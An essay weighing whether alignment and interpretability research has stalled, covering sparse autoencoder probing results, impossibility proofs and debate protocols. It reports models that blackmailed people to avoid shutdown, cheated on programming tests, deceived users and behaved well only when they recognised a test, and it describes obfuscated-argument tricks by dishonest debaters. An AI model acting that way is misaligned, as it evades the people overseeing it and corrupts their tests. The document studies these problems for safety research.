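Early sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small models found latents for DNA sequences and legal language, and later teams scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Researchers hoped the latents would turn out to be the model's real concepts, so that a developer could look up whether a model was representing deception while it gave a reassuring answer. But nobody knows what a language model's real concepts are, so researchers couldn't check the latents against them. Instead, they mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations for a given number of active latents.

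Sparse autoencoder (SAE) scores improved steadily. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. If the goal was to understand models, that count is weak evidence of progress, even though counting each better design as a solved problem would have made this look like one of the fastest-moving lines of research in AI safety.

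### Google DeepMind's comparison

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2025 they reported a test of whether SAEs were useful for anything outside interpretability. They reasoned that a tool that would one day catch a deceptive model should already help with something that was hard before.

They tried to detect whether a user's request is harmful, even when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, with the weights fitted to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Smith and colleagues expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to generalize better to unfamiliar requests, because using so few concepts should make it less likely to fit coincidences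 in the training data.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

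The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and checking prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. When the team ran linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the SAEs, the score on unfamiliar prompts dropped by 0.04 to 0.05, so the SAEs were evidently discarding some of the information the task needed.

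This was a novel prediction in Lakatos's sense, and it failed, but it was only one prediction about one concept. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy mixture that even a perfect SAE would not represent with a few latents. The SAEs also helped in a way that the scores don't reflect. While inspecting the latents, the team noticed that one of those that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned up the data before the comparison, which presumably improved the linear probes too.

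### A wider test

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to recognising grammatical sentences, and ran most of their tests on a model with nine billion parameters. Because they thought SAEs would have an advantage in difficult conditions, they also tested with very few examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data.

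The main comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues simulates a practitioner who, for each dataset, tries every available method on held-back data, picks the best and then uses it on the real test. They ran this once with five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding them brought no meaningful average improvement in the harder conditions either.

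A latent's label can be misleading. For example, a latent for "living room" identified the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who had read only the label would have thought the latent represented the idea of a living room.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. In their own comparison, SAE probes that read only the end of each text beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probes use the whole text, as Anthropic had, the figure rose to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way of using the whole text, it fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.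 Researchers who favor a method can easily make this mistake without any dishonesty, because they spend more time improving that method than the one they are trying to beat.

The study probably also provides the most direct evidence of stagnation. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the eight designs on the same tasks and found that the newer ones did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fourteen months of better designs had produced no clear gain on a task outside the field's own scoring system. But fourteen months is a short time, and performance on probing tasks is itself only a proxy for understanding.

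These two studies aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But they had designed new kinds of SAE, so they would presumably have preferred a different result.

### Could the field's own scores have revealed this?

Researchers would not have needed a special investigation if they had been watching a score that tracked understanding. Two other groups found that the usual scores tracked it poorly.

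Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned no concepts for an SAE to find. They used a common test of whether latents are interpretable, in which one language model describes the text that activates a latent and a language model then tries to pick out more such text from the description. In many settings, and especially with larger models, SAEs scored about as well on random models as on trained ones.

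SAEs may still find something real in trained models. Words are sparse and meaningful, and a random network passes some of that structure along. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models mostly responded to one word or a few, and that latents became less tied to particular words in the later layers only in trained models. The usual scores didn't reflect this difference. The gap between trained and random networks was also clearer in the smallest models, and in earlier research on chess-playing models, SAEs were much better at extracting structure from trained networks than from random ones.

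The true directions in a real model's activations are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They then tested whether four leading SAE designs could recover those directions. In the more realistic version of the test, where some concepts are common and most are rare, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

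TopK did even better when all the concepts were equally common, recovering 99.9% of them while the other three designs recovered almost none. A critic who quotes only the 7% to 9% omits a design that sometimes works. Still, if SAEs miss the rare concepts, that is a problem for safety, because a plan to deceive presumably appears less often in a model's activations than punctuation does.

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues also compared normal SAEs with SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted SAEs nearly matched the normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding specific concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly beat them at editing facts in a model (0.73 against 0.72).

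The result is less damning than "close to random" suggests, because the researchers required a cosine similarity of only 0.8 or more with the starting direction, so training could still add a component of up to 0.6 in another direction. When they fixed the directions completely, one design's reconstruction score fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another's editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which seems right. Both groups of researchers showed that a rising score had been poor evidence of progress, but a poor score doesn't prove that an approach has failed either.

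### Whether to move on

Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority because several groups had found negative results and there were few positive ones. Their own experiment alone, they said, would not have been enough. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, because the hope of a dramatic breakthrough had justified the investment and a breakthrough now looked unlikely. They denied that SAEs were useless and admitted that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to distinguish from fixable ones.

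By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had gone further and given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim, adopting what it calls pragmatic interpretability instead. Researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task as a proxy for it and try the simplest methods first. They give open-ended exploration a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, to show some sign of working. In hindsight, the team thought it had learned little from its first months of SAE research, because nobody knew what a given improvement in reconstruction would let them do.

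One critic objected that important discoveries rarely have a visible path to use. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what mechanics or evolution would be good for, and might never have found out if they had pursued only plans with a payoff within ten years. The objection has some merit, although Newton and Darwin, like Copernicus, are famous successes. Taken to its conclusion, it would mean that no approach could ever be shown to have stalled, since it might always prove useful later. The DeepMind team accepts that basic research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it. But the team thinks too many people already do it, because it is the work researchers most enjoy.

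In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI interpretability researcher writing in a personal capacity argues for continuing with the old goal of full understanding. The researcher thinks it is worth the trouble because methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, and compares it to using a debugger on a program instead of scattering print statements through the code.

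The essay also measures progress by how few model components are needed to explain a behaviour. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each containing 64 channels. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The researcher acknowledges that this comparison somewhat favours the new work, because the team trains special models that are easier to interpret, while the 2022 study examined an existing one. Every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that the researcher can think of.

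A zero like that could belong to a hopeless programme or a young one, and Laudan's rule doesn't distinguish between them. Laurie Anne Whitt, a philosopher whose work Fischer discusses, adds some signs of promise that don't depend on past results. An approach looks better if it gives researchers specific things to do next, or if they have just acquired a powerful new instrument. Ambitious interpretability does fairly well on both, since specially trained models are a new instrument and the essay lists several ways to use them. A commenter on the essay doubts that the goal is achievable, because a large model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind, but still wants most of this research to continue.

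The evidence justified moving people away from making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but it gives much less support to abandoning SAEs. They remain useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, which a linear probe can't do because it needs labelled examples. The results are weaker still as an argument against interpretability in general. The linear probe that beat the SAEs also reads a model's internals, so its success is evidence against the contrarian claim that we can't learn anything useful from them.

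### Has alignment research as a whole stalled?

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, published an assessment called *Alignment is not solved* in 2026. He had been nervous in early 2025 because companies were training models much more heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success, and several of the resulting models behaved badly. Some cheated on programming tests or deceived people, and most were willing to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about the problem, which he later said "didn't age well".

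The main evidence for improvement comes from automated audits. One AI system sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the model to misbehave. Another system judges what happened. On this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over roughly the same period. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which includes blackmail.

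Six months of large gains is not stagnation by any reasonable count, but the audits have a weakness. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is a test. When Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on some of Anthropic's existing tests, researchers suppressed the internal signal that the model was being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Leike considers this effect small compared with the overall improvement. With Opus 4.5, the company removed a dataset that had been making the model suspicious of tests, and the model became both less suspicious and better behaved. That is reassuring, though it comes from the company that sells the model. (It was also interpretability research that uncovered the 8%, using a simple technique that SAEs had failed to beat.)

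Leike is much less optimistic about "hard fuzzy tasks", his term for difficult tasks with no clear right answer to grade against, such as judging whether a research idea is any good. His team spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve the supervision of AI on these tasks, but made little progress and doesn't really understand why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from extended reasoning, which makes them a poor test of methods that rely on it.

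In the same year, the same team improved quickly where it could measure success and hardly at all where it couldn't. Whether alignment has stalled depends on how much weight we give to the problems where the team couldn't measure success. Leike says that current work is on "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, many of today's methods will no longer work as they do now.

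Leike doesn't think people have to solve that harder problem themselves. He argues that it would be enough to build an AI system that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People could still check its work, since it would be at their level and in their own field. Much of the research is measurable, and where it depends on taste, the system could try many things and repeat the most interesting experiments.

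A reader's reply to the assessment addresses the weak point of this plan. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model, or of closely related models, would tend to make the same mistakes in the small judgements made throughout research, such as which results to plot or which odd pattern to follow up. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, a thousand copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent researchers, so having them repeat an experiment would add little.

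### Progress that is too slow

An approach can improve and still fall behind. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes this case in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), whose graphs show his intuitions and contain no data. Barak thinks models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes of using them. They still cheat, say false things and fall for attacks, and are far from reliable enough for the most serious uses.

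Barak nevertheless sees no plateau. He had thought that alignment might stop improving once models outgrew what people could reliably supervise. He thinks models have arguably passed that point and alignment has kept improving, partly because models don't seem to conspire with each other and so can monitor each other. If they began to scheme, it would become hard even to measure how aligned they are. He also doesn't think current models are good enough to take over alignment research, and he points out that companies will meanwhile keep using them for increasingly important work.

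This is a better argument for a contrarian than stagnation, because the contrarian can accept that the established approach works. But it requires an estimate of how much alignment is needed and by when, and Barak drew his lines by intuition.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that most alignment research doesn't address the main difficulty, so progress in it is little evidence of whether the problem is getting solved. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point suddenly begin to work across many new areas while its good behaviour fails to carry over, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people eventually became clever enough to invent birth control.

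Soares goes through a series of research plans and asks whether each would solve this problem if it worked as its supporters hope. He thinks training AI systems to be truthful fails this test. He would welcome a system that stayed truthful after the turn, but says we don't know how to make a system keep any goal through it, even one as simple as making diamonds. He thinks breaking AI up into narrow services also fails, because either the services are too weak to matter or one of them contains the whole problem. He credits John Wentworth's attempt to find a common mathematical structure behind concepts with at least addressing the problem if it succeeds, though he doubts it will.

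Soares wants more interpretability research. But for it to solve the main problem, the tools would have to keep working after the "sharp left turn", the system would have to happen to be built in a way that lets people direct it, and the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding to do so. Soares doubts each of these, and thinks the progress so far is consistent with never meeting all three conditions.

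Much here depends on whether the sharp left turn will happen, and Soares mostly relies on an earlier essay for that claim. He imagines critics saying that he is overconfident and that fairly modest training methods might be enough. If progress is gradual, researchers can correct each failure before the next model arrives. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. He believes "we can fail at it many times and still be OK" because AI has improved smoothly and, in his view, no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage.

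Good behaviour in today's models can't refute Soares, because he expects the failure later. But he can't expect to persuade others with a prediction that can be tested only when it is too late to act. Lakatos would ask what his view predicts in the meantime that its rivals don't. One candidate is that good behaviour should carry over less well the further models move from their training tasks, even as ordinary test scores keep rising. Researchers could measure that now. Leike's trouble with fuzzy tasks is somewhat similar, but it concerns whether training helps on those tasks, not whether a model's goals change.

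Soares's way of questioning plans is useful even to people who reject the sharp left turn hypothesis. In 2023, SAE researchers would have benefited from asking what perfect reconstruction would let them do, and how close to perfect it would have to get for that.

### What researchers think

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and found that few thought the field was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived. The survey is now only of historical interest, because it predates the improvements that Leike describes and some researchers have since become more optimistic. For example, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, has sharply lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

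The people Transformer interviewed or quoted disagree less than their conclusions suggest, though they aren't a representative sample of the field. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, agrees with Leike that supervising systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how current methods will work on it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, but he expects many things to break once models far exceed human ability.

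If a new survey's only question were whether alignment is "on track", it would lump these views together. Asking researchers two questions would be more informative: whether current methods are making current models safer, and how likely those methods are to work on models whose output people can't check. Someone who answers yes to the first and gives a low probability for the second has a reason to look for another approach, even though they don't think the established one has stalled.

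## What proofs of fundamental limits justify

Defenders of an established approach can answer almost any complaint about slow progress by asking for more time. Time wouldn't help if the approach could never reach its goal, so a contrarian who could prove that would have a much stronger case than one who points to a few bad years. The proof would have to establish a fundamental limit, meaning that no method of a defined class can achieve a defined goal under stated assumptions. People who cite such proofs in arguments tend to drop the class, the goal or the assumptions. Five questions help to put them back:

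1. Which methods does the proof cover?
2. Which goal does it rule out?
3. Does it concern every possible case, or typical ones?
4. Which assumptions does it need?
5. Does the proposed alternative escape it?

### Rice's theorem

People who doubt that anyone can verify an AI system sometimes cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have a certain behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

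No program can perfectly check whether other programs will ever print a certain password. If we had such a checker, then for any program P, we could write a new program that silently runs P and then prints the password. The new program would print the password if and only if P eventually stops, so the checker would tell us whether P stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

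The theorem shows that no checker that runs on a computer, including an AI system, however capable, can always answer and always be right. A checker can still avoid ever being wrong if it may return "don't know" for some programs. An engineer can use such a checker by rejecting every program it doesn't confirm is safe, which means rejecting some safe ones too.

The theorem also concerns all programs at once, and particular programs can be easy. A one-line program that prints "hello" plainly never prints the password. Engineers can also design a system so that the proof is short. Suppose a filter deletes the password from whatever an untrusted program tries to display. Anyone can prove that the combination never displays the password, without understanding the untrusted program at all. (It might still display the password backwards, so the proof is only as good as the definition of the property.)

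Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory. A language model that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle we could try them all. In practice, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. That is far too many to try, but because of the size of the search rather than Rice's theorem. A model that works in a loop and writes to files is closer to the kind of program the theorem assumes.

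A contrarian who cites the theorem against current AI systems usually wants to build a different kind. Those systems would also be programs, so the theorem would apply to them too unless the contrarian restricted their design to make them easy to verify. This is the idea behind formal verification as a research programme. Researchers taking the established approach could adopt similar restrictions for parts of their systems.

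### A proof that covers the wrong range

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the far more sweeping argument that aligning AI through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction. Yao offers five "pillars of impossibility", each supposedly sufficient on its own to prove this. At least two are definite enough to check.

One supporting claim is that nobody can feasibly verify that a capable system is safe. Yao defines a system's alignment error as the share of inputs on which it behaves unsafely. To prove the claim, Yao takes a logical formula with yes-or-no variables and builds a system that behaves safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The system has zero alignment error only if every input makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, and most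 computer scientists think there isn't one.

If the formula fails on a single input, the error is 1 in 2ᵐ, so the proof works only for error thresholds below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao nevertheless applies it to a requirement of at most one failure in a billion, which supposedly falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. In fact the requirement leaves that range as systems become more complex:

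| Input length m | Thresholds the proof covers | Covers one in a billion? | Number of possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | yes | 1,024 |
| 29 | below 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | yes | 537 million |
| 30 | below 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | no | 1.07 billion |
| 100 | below 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | no | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Where the proof covers the requirement, a computer can try every input. For larger systems, random testing works well. If three billion random inputs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a billion, however large m is. But the tests must resemble real use and someone must recognise the failures, neither of which is easy.

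Yao replies to such objections that a capable system won't meet inputs at random. It will look for the edge cases that serve its goals, and it may behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Many people in AI safety share this worry, and it may well be right, but it is an argument about how AI systems will behave that no theorem supports. The reply also undermines Yao's own definition of error, which counts unsafe inputs whether or not anything is searching for them.

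Yao's argument also rests on a theorem that safe networks have measure zero among all possible settings of a network's weights, so a random network would have no chance of being safe. The proof gives each network a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and calls the network safe if the margin is at least ε. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network's margin below ε. But if a network's margin is greater than ε, continuity implies that it stays above ε under any small enough change. Similarly, if the law requires houses to stand at least five metres from a cliff, a house ten metres away stays legal when it shifts by a centimetre. So if even one network has a margin greater than ε, a region of safe networks surrounds it, and the set of safe networks has measure greater than zero.

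Yao's own experiment also fits badly with the theorem. Of 50,000 random systems, simpler than the networks in the proof, 186 (0.372%) met the chosen safety threshold, whereas a set of measure zero would have produced none. Rarity alone wouldn't prove much anyway, since training finds networks that play good chess even though they are extremely rare among random networks.

Yao ends with three ways forward: limit what AI systems can do, accept a risk that only testing and monitoring can reduce, or invent systems that are safe by construction. This conclusion is much milder than the abstract. Red-teaming and evaluations are already forms of testing and monitoring, so much established research would remain useful under the second option.

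### When every bend is a catastrophe

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, goes further and lists research programmes that the mathematics supposedly rules out, including interpretability, debate between AI systems, automated verification and the use of AI for alignment research. A universal approximator is a type of network that can match any continuous function as closely as we like, given enough neurons. Yao dismisses debate in one line, arguing that complex reasoning requires a universal approximator and that universal approximators are catastrophic.

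Much therefore depends on what "catastrophic" means. A ReLU neuron, a very common kind, outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which the output rises in a straight line. The output bends at the threshold but doesn't jump. Yao's analysis of ReLU networks counts these bends as catastrophes. For a network with two inputs and 100 neurons, Yao calculates that over 40% of the input space is "catastrophically unstable", meaning that it lies within 0.01 of a bend. That figure would stay the same even if we set the final layer's weights to zero, which would make the network give the same harmless answer to every input.

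Yao also calculates that a safe network can have a complexity of at most about 0.000028, measured in neurons or parameters. By this standard, a heating controller with two inputs and a single neuron, which computes max(0, target temperature − room temperature), is more than 35,000 times too complex to be safe.

In the formula behind that number, the share of catastrophic points rises as the disturbance shrinks. This is backwards, because a network should withstand a small disturbance more easily than a large one. For the 100-neuron network, the formula gives practically 100%, while Yao's other formula gives 43%.

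What a type of network can do is also different from what a trained network will do. Universal approximators can imitate badly behaved functions, but they can equally imitate safe and useful ones, provided these are continuous. A computer couldn't settle this dispute by checking the proofs, because it could confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that a bend in a graph should be called a catastrophe.

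Yao concedes that the failures are often latent. A random input is unlikely to trigger one, although an attacker can find one easily. Attackers keep finding inputs that fool neural networks, which is a good reason to distrust any promise of perfect control, but interpretability and debate can be useful without perfect control. Yao compares the result to the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. Engineers who accepted that law kept building engines and used it to work out how efficient an engine could be.

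The theorem wouldn't help a contrarian choose a different approach either. If every useful universal approximator were unsafe, any alternative that used neural networks would be unsafe too.

### Limits that come with conditions

The title of Karpowicz's (2025) *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* is equally alarming, but the paper's claim is much more careful. Karpowicz treats a language model as an auction in which components with partial knowledge compete to shape the answer. An ideal answer would report that knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the components supplied, draw on every relevant component and be the best answer the knowledge allows. The theorem is that no way of combining the components can meet all four conditions when a query puts them in competition over knowledge they share.

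For example, a model may have learned that two countries held trade talks and what one of them wanted, but not how the talks ended. If a user asks about the outcome, the model can invent a deal, claim to have no information, or give the partial information it has and disappoint the user.

Karpowicz calls the condition about contested facts a switch, because turning it off removes the conflict in the models the paper examines. Karpowicz proves separate theorems for probability forecasts and for a simplified transformer (the kind of network behind most language models), and doesn't claim they are all one result. The theorems establish excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer, so they don't show that every model or every query must go wrong. One can reasonably doubt that parts of a network behave like bidders, but at least it is clear which assumption to doubt. Karpowicz also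 offers the more modest goal of checking whether an answer stays within a given body of evidence, though an answer that passes can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that an impossibility result can serve as a design specification, but only if a designer can calculate in advance where the limit lies and the penalty for crossing it, and has a rule for what to do instead. Guo's main example is the number of reasoning steps after which a transformer's accuracy collapses, no matter how much it is trained. Guo puts this limit between 19 and 31 steps for twelve transformer architectures. Below the limit, the model can reason step by step. Up to twice the limit, it should check its work redundantly, and beyond that it should hand the task to an external tool.

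Redundant checking can be worthwhile well below the limit. If a question about financial regulation takes 12 steps and each has a 3% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. Redundant checks should reduce this to 3.2% if errors are independent. Guo measured 4.7% and attributes the difference to correlated errors.

This is a much more useful way to state a limit, but the specific numbers are less certain than the theorem. The theorem only bounds how fast the limit can grow with the size of the network. To get an actual number of steps, Guo fitted a formula to measurements:

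number of steps ≈ 2.74 × ln(number of layers) × √ln(width)

For a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives 27.4, and tests found about 27. A new architecture could deviate from the formula without contradicting the theorem. The limit applies to models that reason without tools, so it supports giving them tools rather than abandoning them.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

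Debate shows what can happen to an approach after it meets an apparent limit. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge who couldn't have worked it out alone. They narrow the dispute round by round until it depends on something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large software change. Its opponent attacks one function, then one step in that function, and finally the version of a library that the step uses, which the judge can look up.

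Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited time could use a debate between two AIs to settle questions whose full arguments are far too long to read. But they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who were good at critical reasoning but weak at physics. The researchers changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters' tricks, but one trick still worked after all the changes. Another trick was to make ambiguous statements and later choose whichever meaning suited the debater, so the new rules let an opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

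RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. If the judge picks one claim to examine, the dishonest debater can split it the same way. Both debaters know that the argument contains an error, but neither can find it.

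Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might learn to recognise this particular example, but they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these apparently looked no different from honest ones. To build one, you choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong, and then defend the subclaim in the same way. In a version using formal logic, two rounds produce four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds, one of 1,024 claims is false, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so the judge can't reject an argument on those grounds.

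The debaters could write out their complete arguments for each other to search, but this works only if the arguments are short enough. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version of the argument that a person can follow may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that their original hope for debate had been "overly optimistic". A judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for someone to find an error in it, or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they believed that many important decisions have no such argument. They said they had no fix and couldn't see how to tell the two kinds of argument apart, but they didn't prove that debate must fail.

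### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest player no longer has to find the error. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice chooses one where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She then divides that subclaim, and they continue until a person judges the last one. Apart from a small reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, Alice gains only by correctly predicting the direction of his errors, and she gains more when the errors are larger.

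Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten and neither player knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely choose a true one, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again in the next round, he will be off by at most 0.01, so she can't benefit from an error she can't find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low without needing vastly more computing power than she has, even if she obfuscates. To do well, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subquestion correctly, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing.

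For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion requires 100 steps to all be correct, ρ = 100. Mathematical proofs often require every step to be correct, and the researchers suggest that debaters could give the mathematical parts to a proof checker and debate the rest.

Stability also affects the number of debates needed. With five subclaims in each of five rounds, a judge who follows random subclaims would need about 5⁵ = 3,125 debates to catch a single hidden error. In the new protocol, the number needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ to the power of the number of rounds, which is 32 for five rounds if ρ = 2. But the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five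 subclaims and a billion for ten, so Alice couldn't present a hundred studies as separate subclaims in one round.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct that strategy, because every step requires the correct answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether training would find such a strategy. The theorem also concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong.

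An earlier preprint of the proof defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found the error and corrected the definition in a version dated July 2026. A contrarian should check proofs that an approach works as carefully as proofs that it can't work.

The abstract's word "mitigates" describes the protocol's effect on obfuscation better than the title's "avoiding". If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, she loses even when she is right. Like the checker that may answer "don't know", the protocol gains safety by not accepting some true answers.

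### Leaving, repairing or lowering the goal

In 2020, the obfuscated arguments problem was a reason, supported by experiments, to think that making debate work seemed hard. It did not prove debate impossible, and five years later a change in the rules solved part of it. Results from sparse autoencoders have plateaued, but a better design might still improve them. Either kind of evidence can be a good reason to move people to other work, but only a proof can rule out methods that nobody has invented yet, and only those in the class it covers.

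A limit justifies leaving an approach when it rules out something people need, its assumptions hold in practice, and another method avoids the limit. Guo mentions the example of sorting. Any method that sorts n different numbers by comparing them two at a time needs roughly n log n comparisons in the worst case, which is at least 18 million for a million numbers. But if they are seven-digit ticket numbers, a programmer can tick each one off in a table of all ten million possible numbers and then read the table in order. This produces the same sorted list without comparing the numbers to each other, so the proof doesn't apply. Neither of Yao's papers includes such an alternative.

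If the limit depends on an assumption that researchers can change, they should try to repair the approach first. The original version of debate required the honest player to locate an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that requirement but added an assumption of stability. Researchers now have to find out how many important questions have stable arguments, which is a much more specific problem than whether debate can work.

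When no repair works and no alternative avoids the limit, researchers can still aim for a weaker goal. An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras did this in 2024 by requiring debaters to write out the complete argument. It avoids obfuscation but can't handle arguments too long to write down. That may be good enough for reviewing a modest change to a program but useless for overseeing a system whose reasoning is far too long to write out. If meeting the weaker goal isn't enough to make a system safe, the limit is a reason not to deploy that system, whether or not the research continues.

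## How to judge an alternative that has not been tested

A proof that one approach can't reach its goal doesn't show that the alternative can. The alternative may fail for the same reason or for one that nobody has found yet. Contrarians easily overlook this because their own proposal has never failed, even though nobody has tested it.

Refuting one idea establishes another only when exactly one of them must be right. Fischer describes Isaac Newton's prism experiment as coming close to meeting this condition. Sunlight was either uniform or a mixture of different rays. Newton used one prism to spread a beam into colours, then passed part of the spectrum through a hole and into a second prism. The second prism bent different parts of the spectrum by different amounts, so sunlight was a mixture.

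Two research directions can both fail, so a good criticism of one doesn't necessarily make the other more likely to work. Suppose a researcher gives training on feedback a 40% chance of working on very capable systems and an alternative a 5% chance, and treats the two as independent. If a good criticism then lowers the 40% to 10%, the alternative's chance is still 5%, and the chance that neither works rises from 57% to about 86%. The criticism does strengthen the case for the alternative by making its success more useful, since the chance that only the alternative works rises from 3% to 4.5%.

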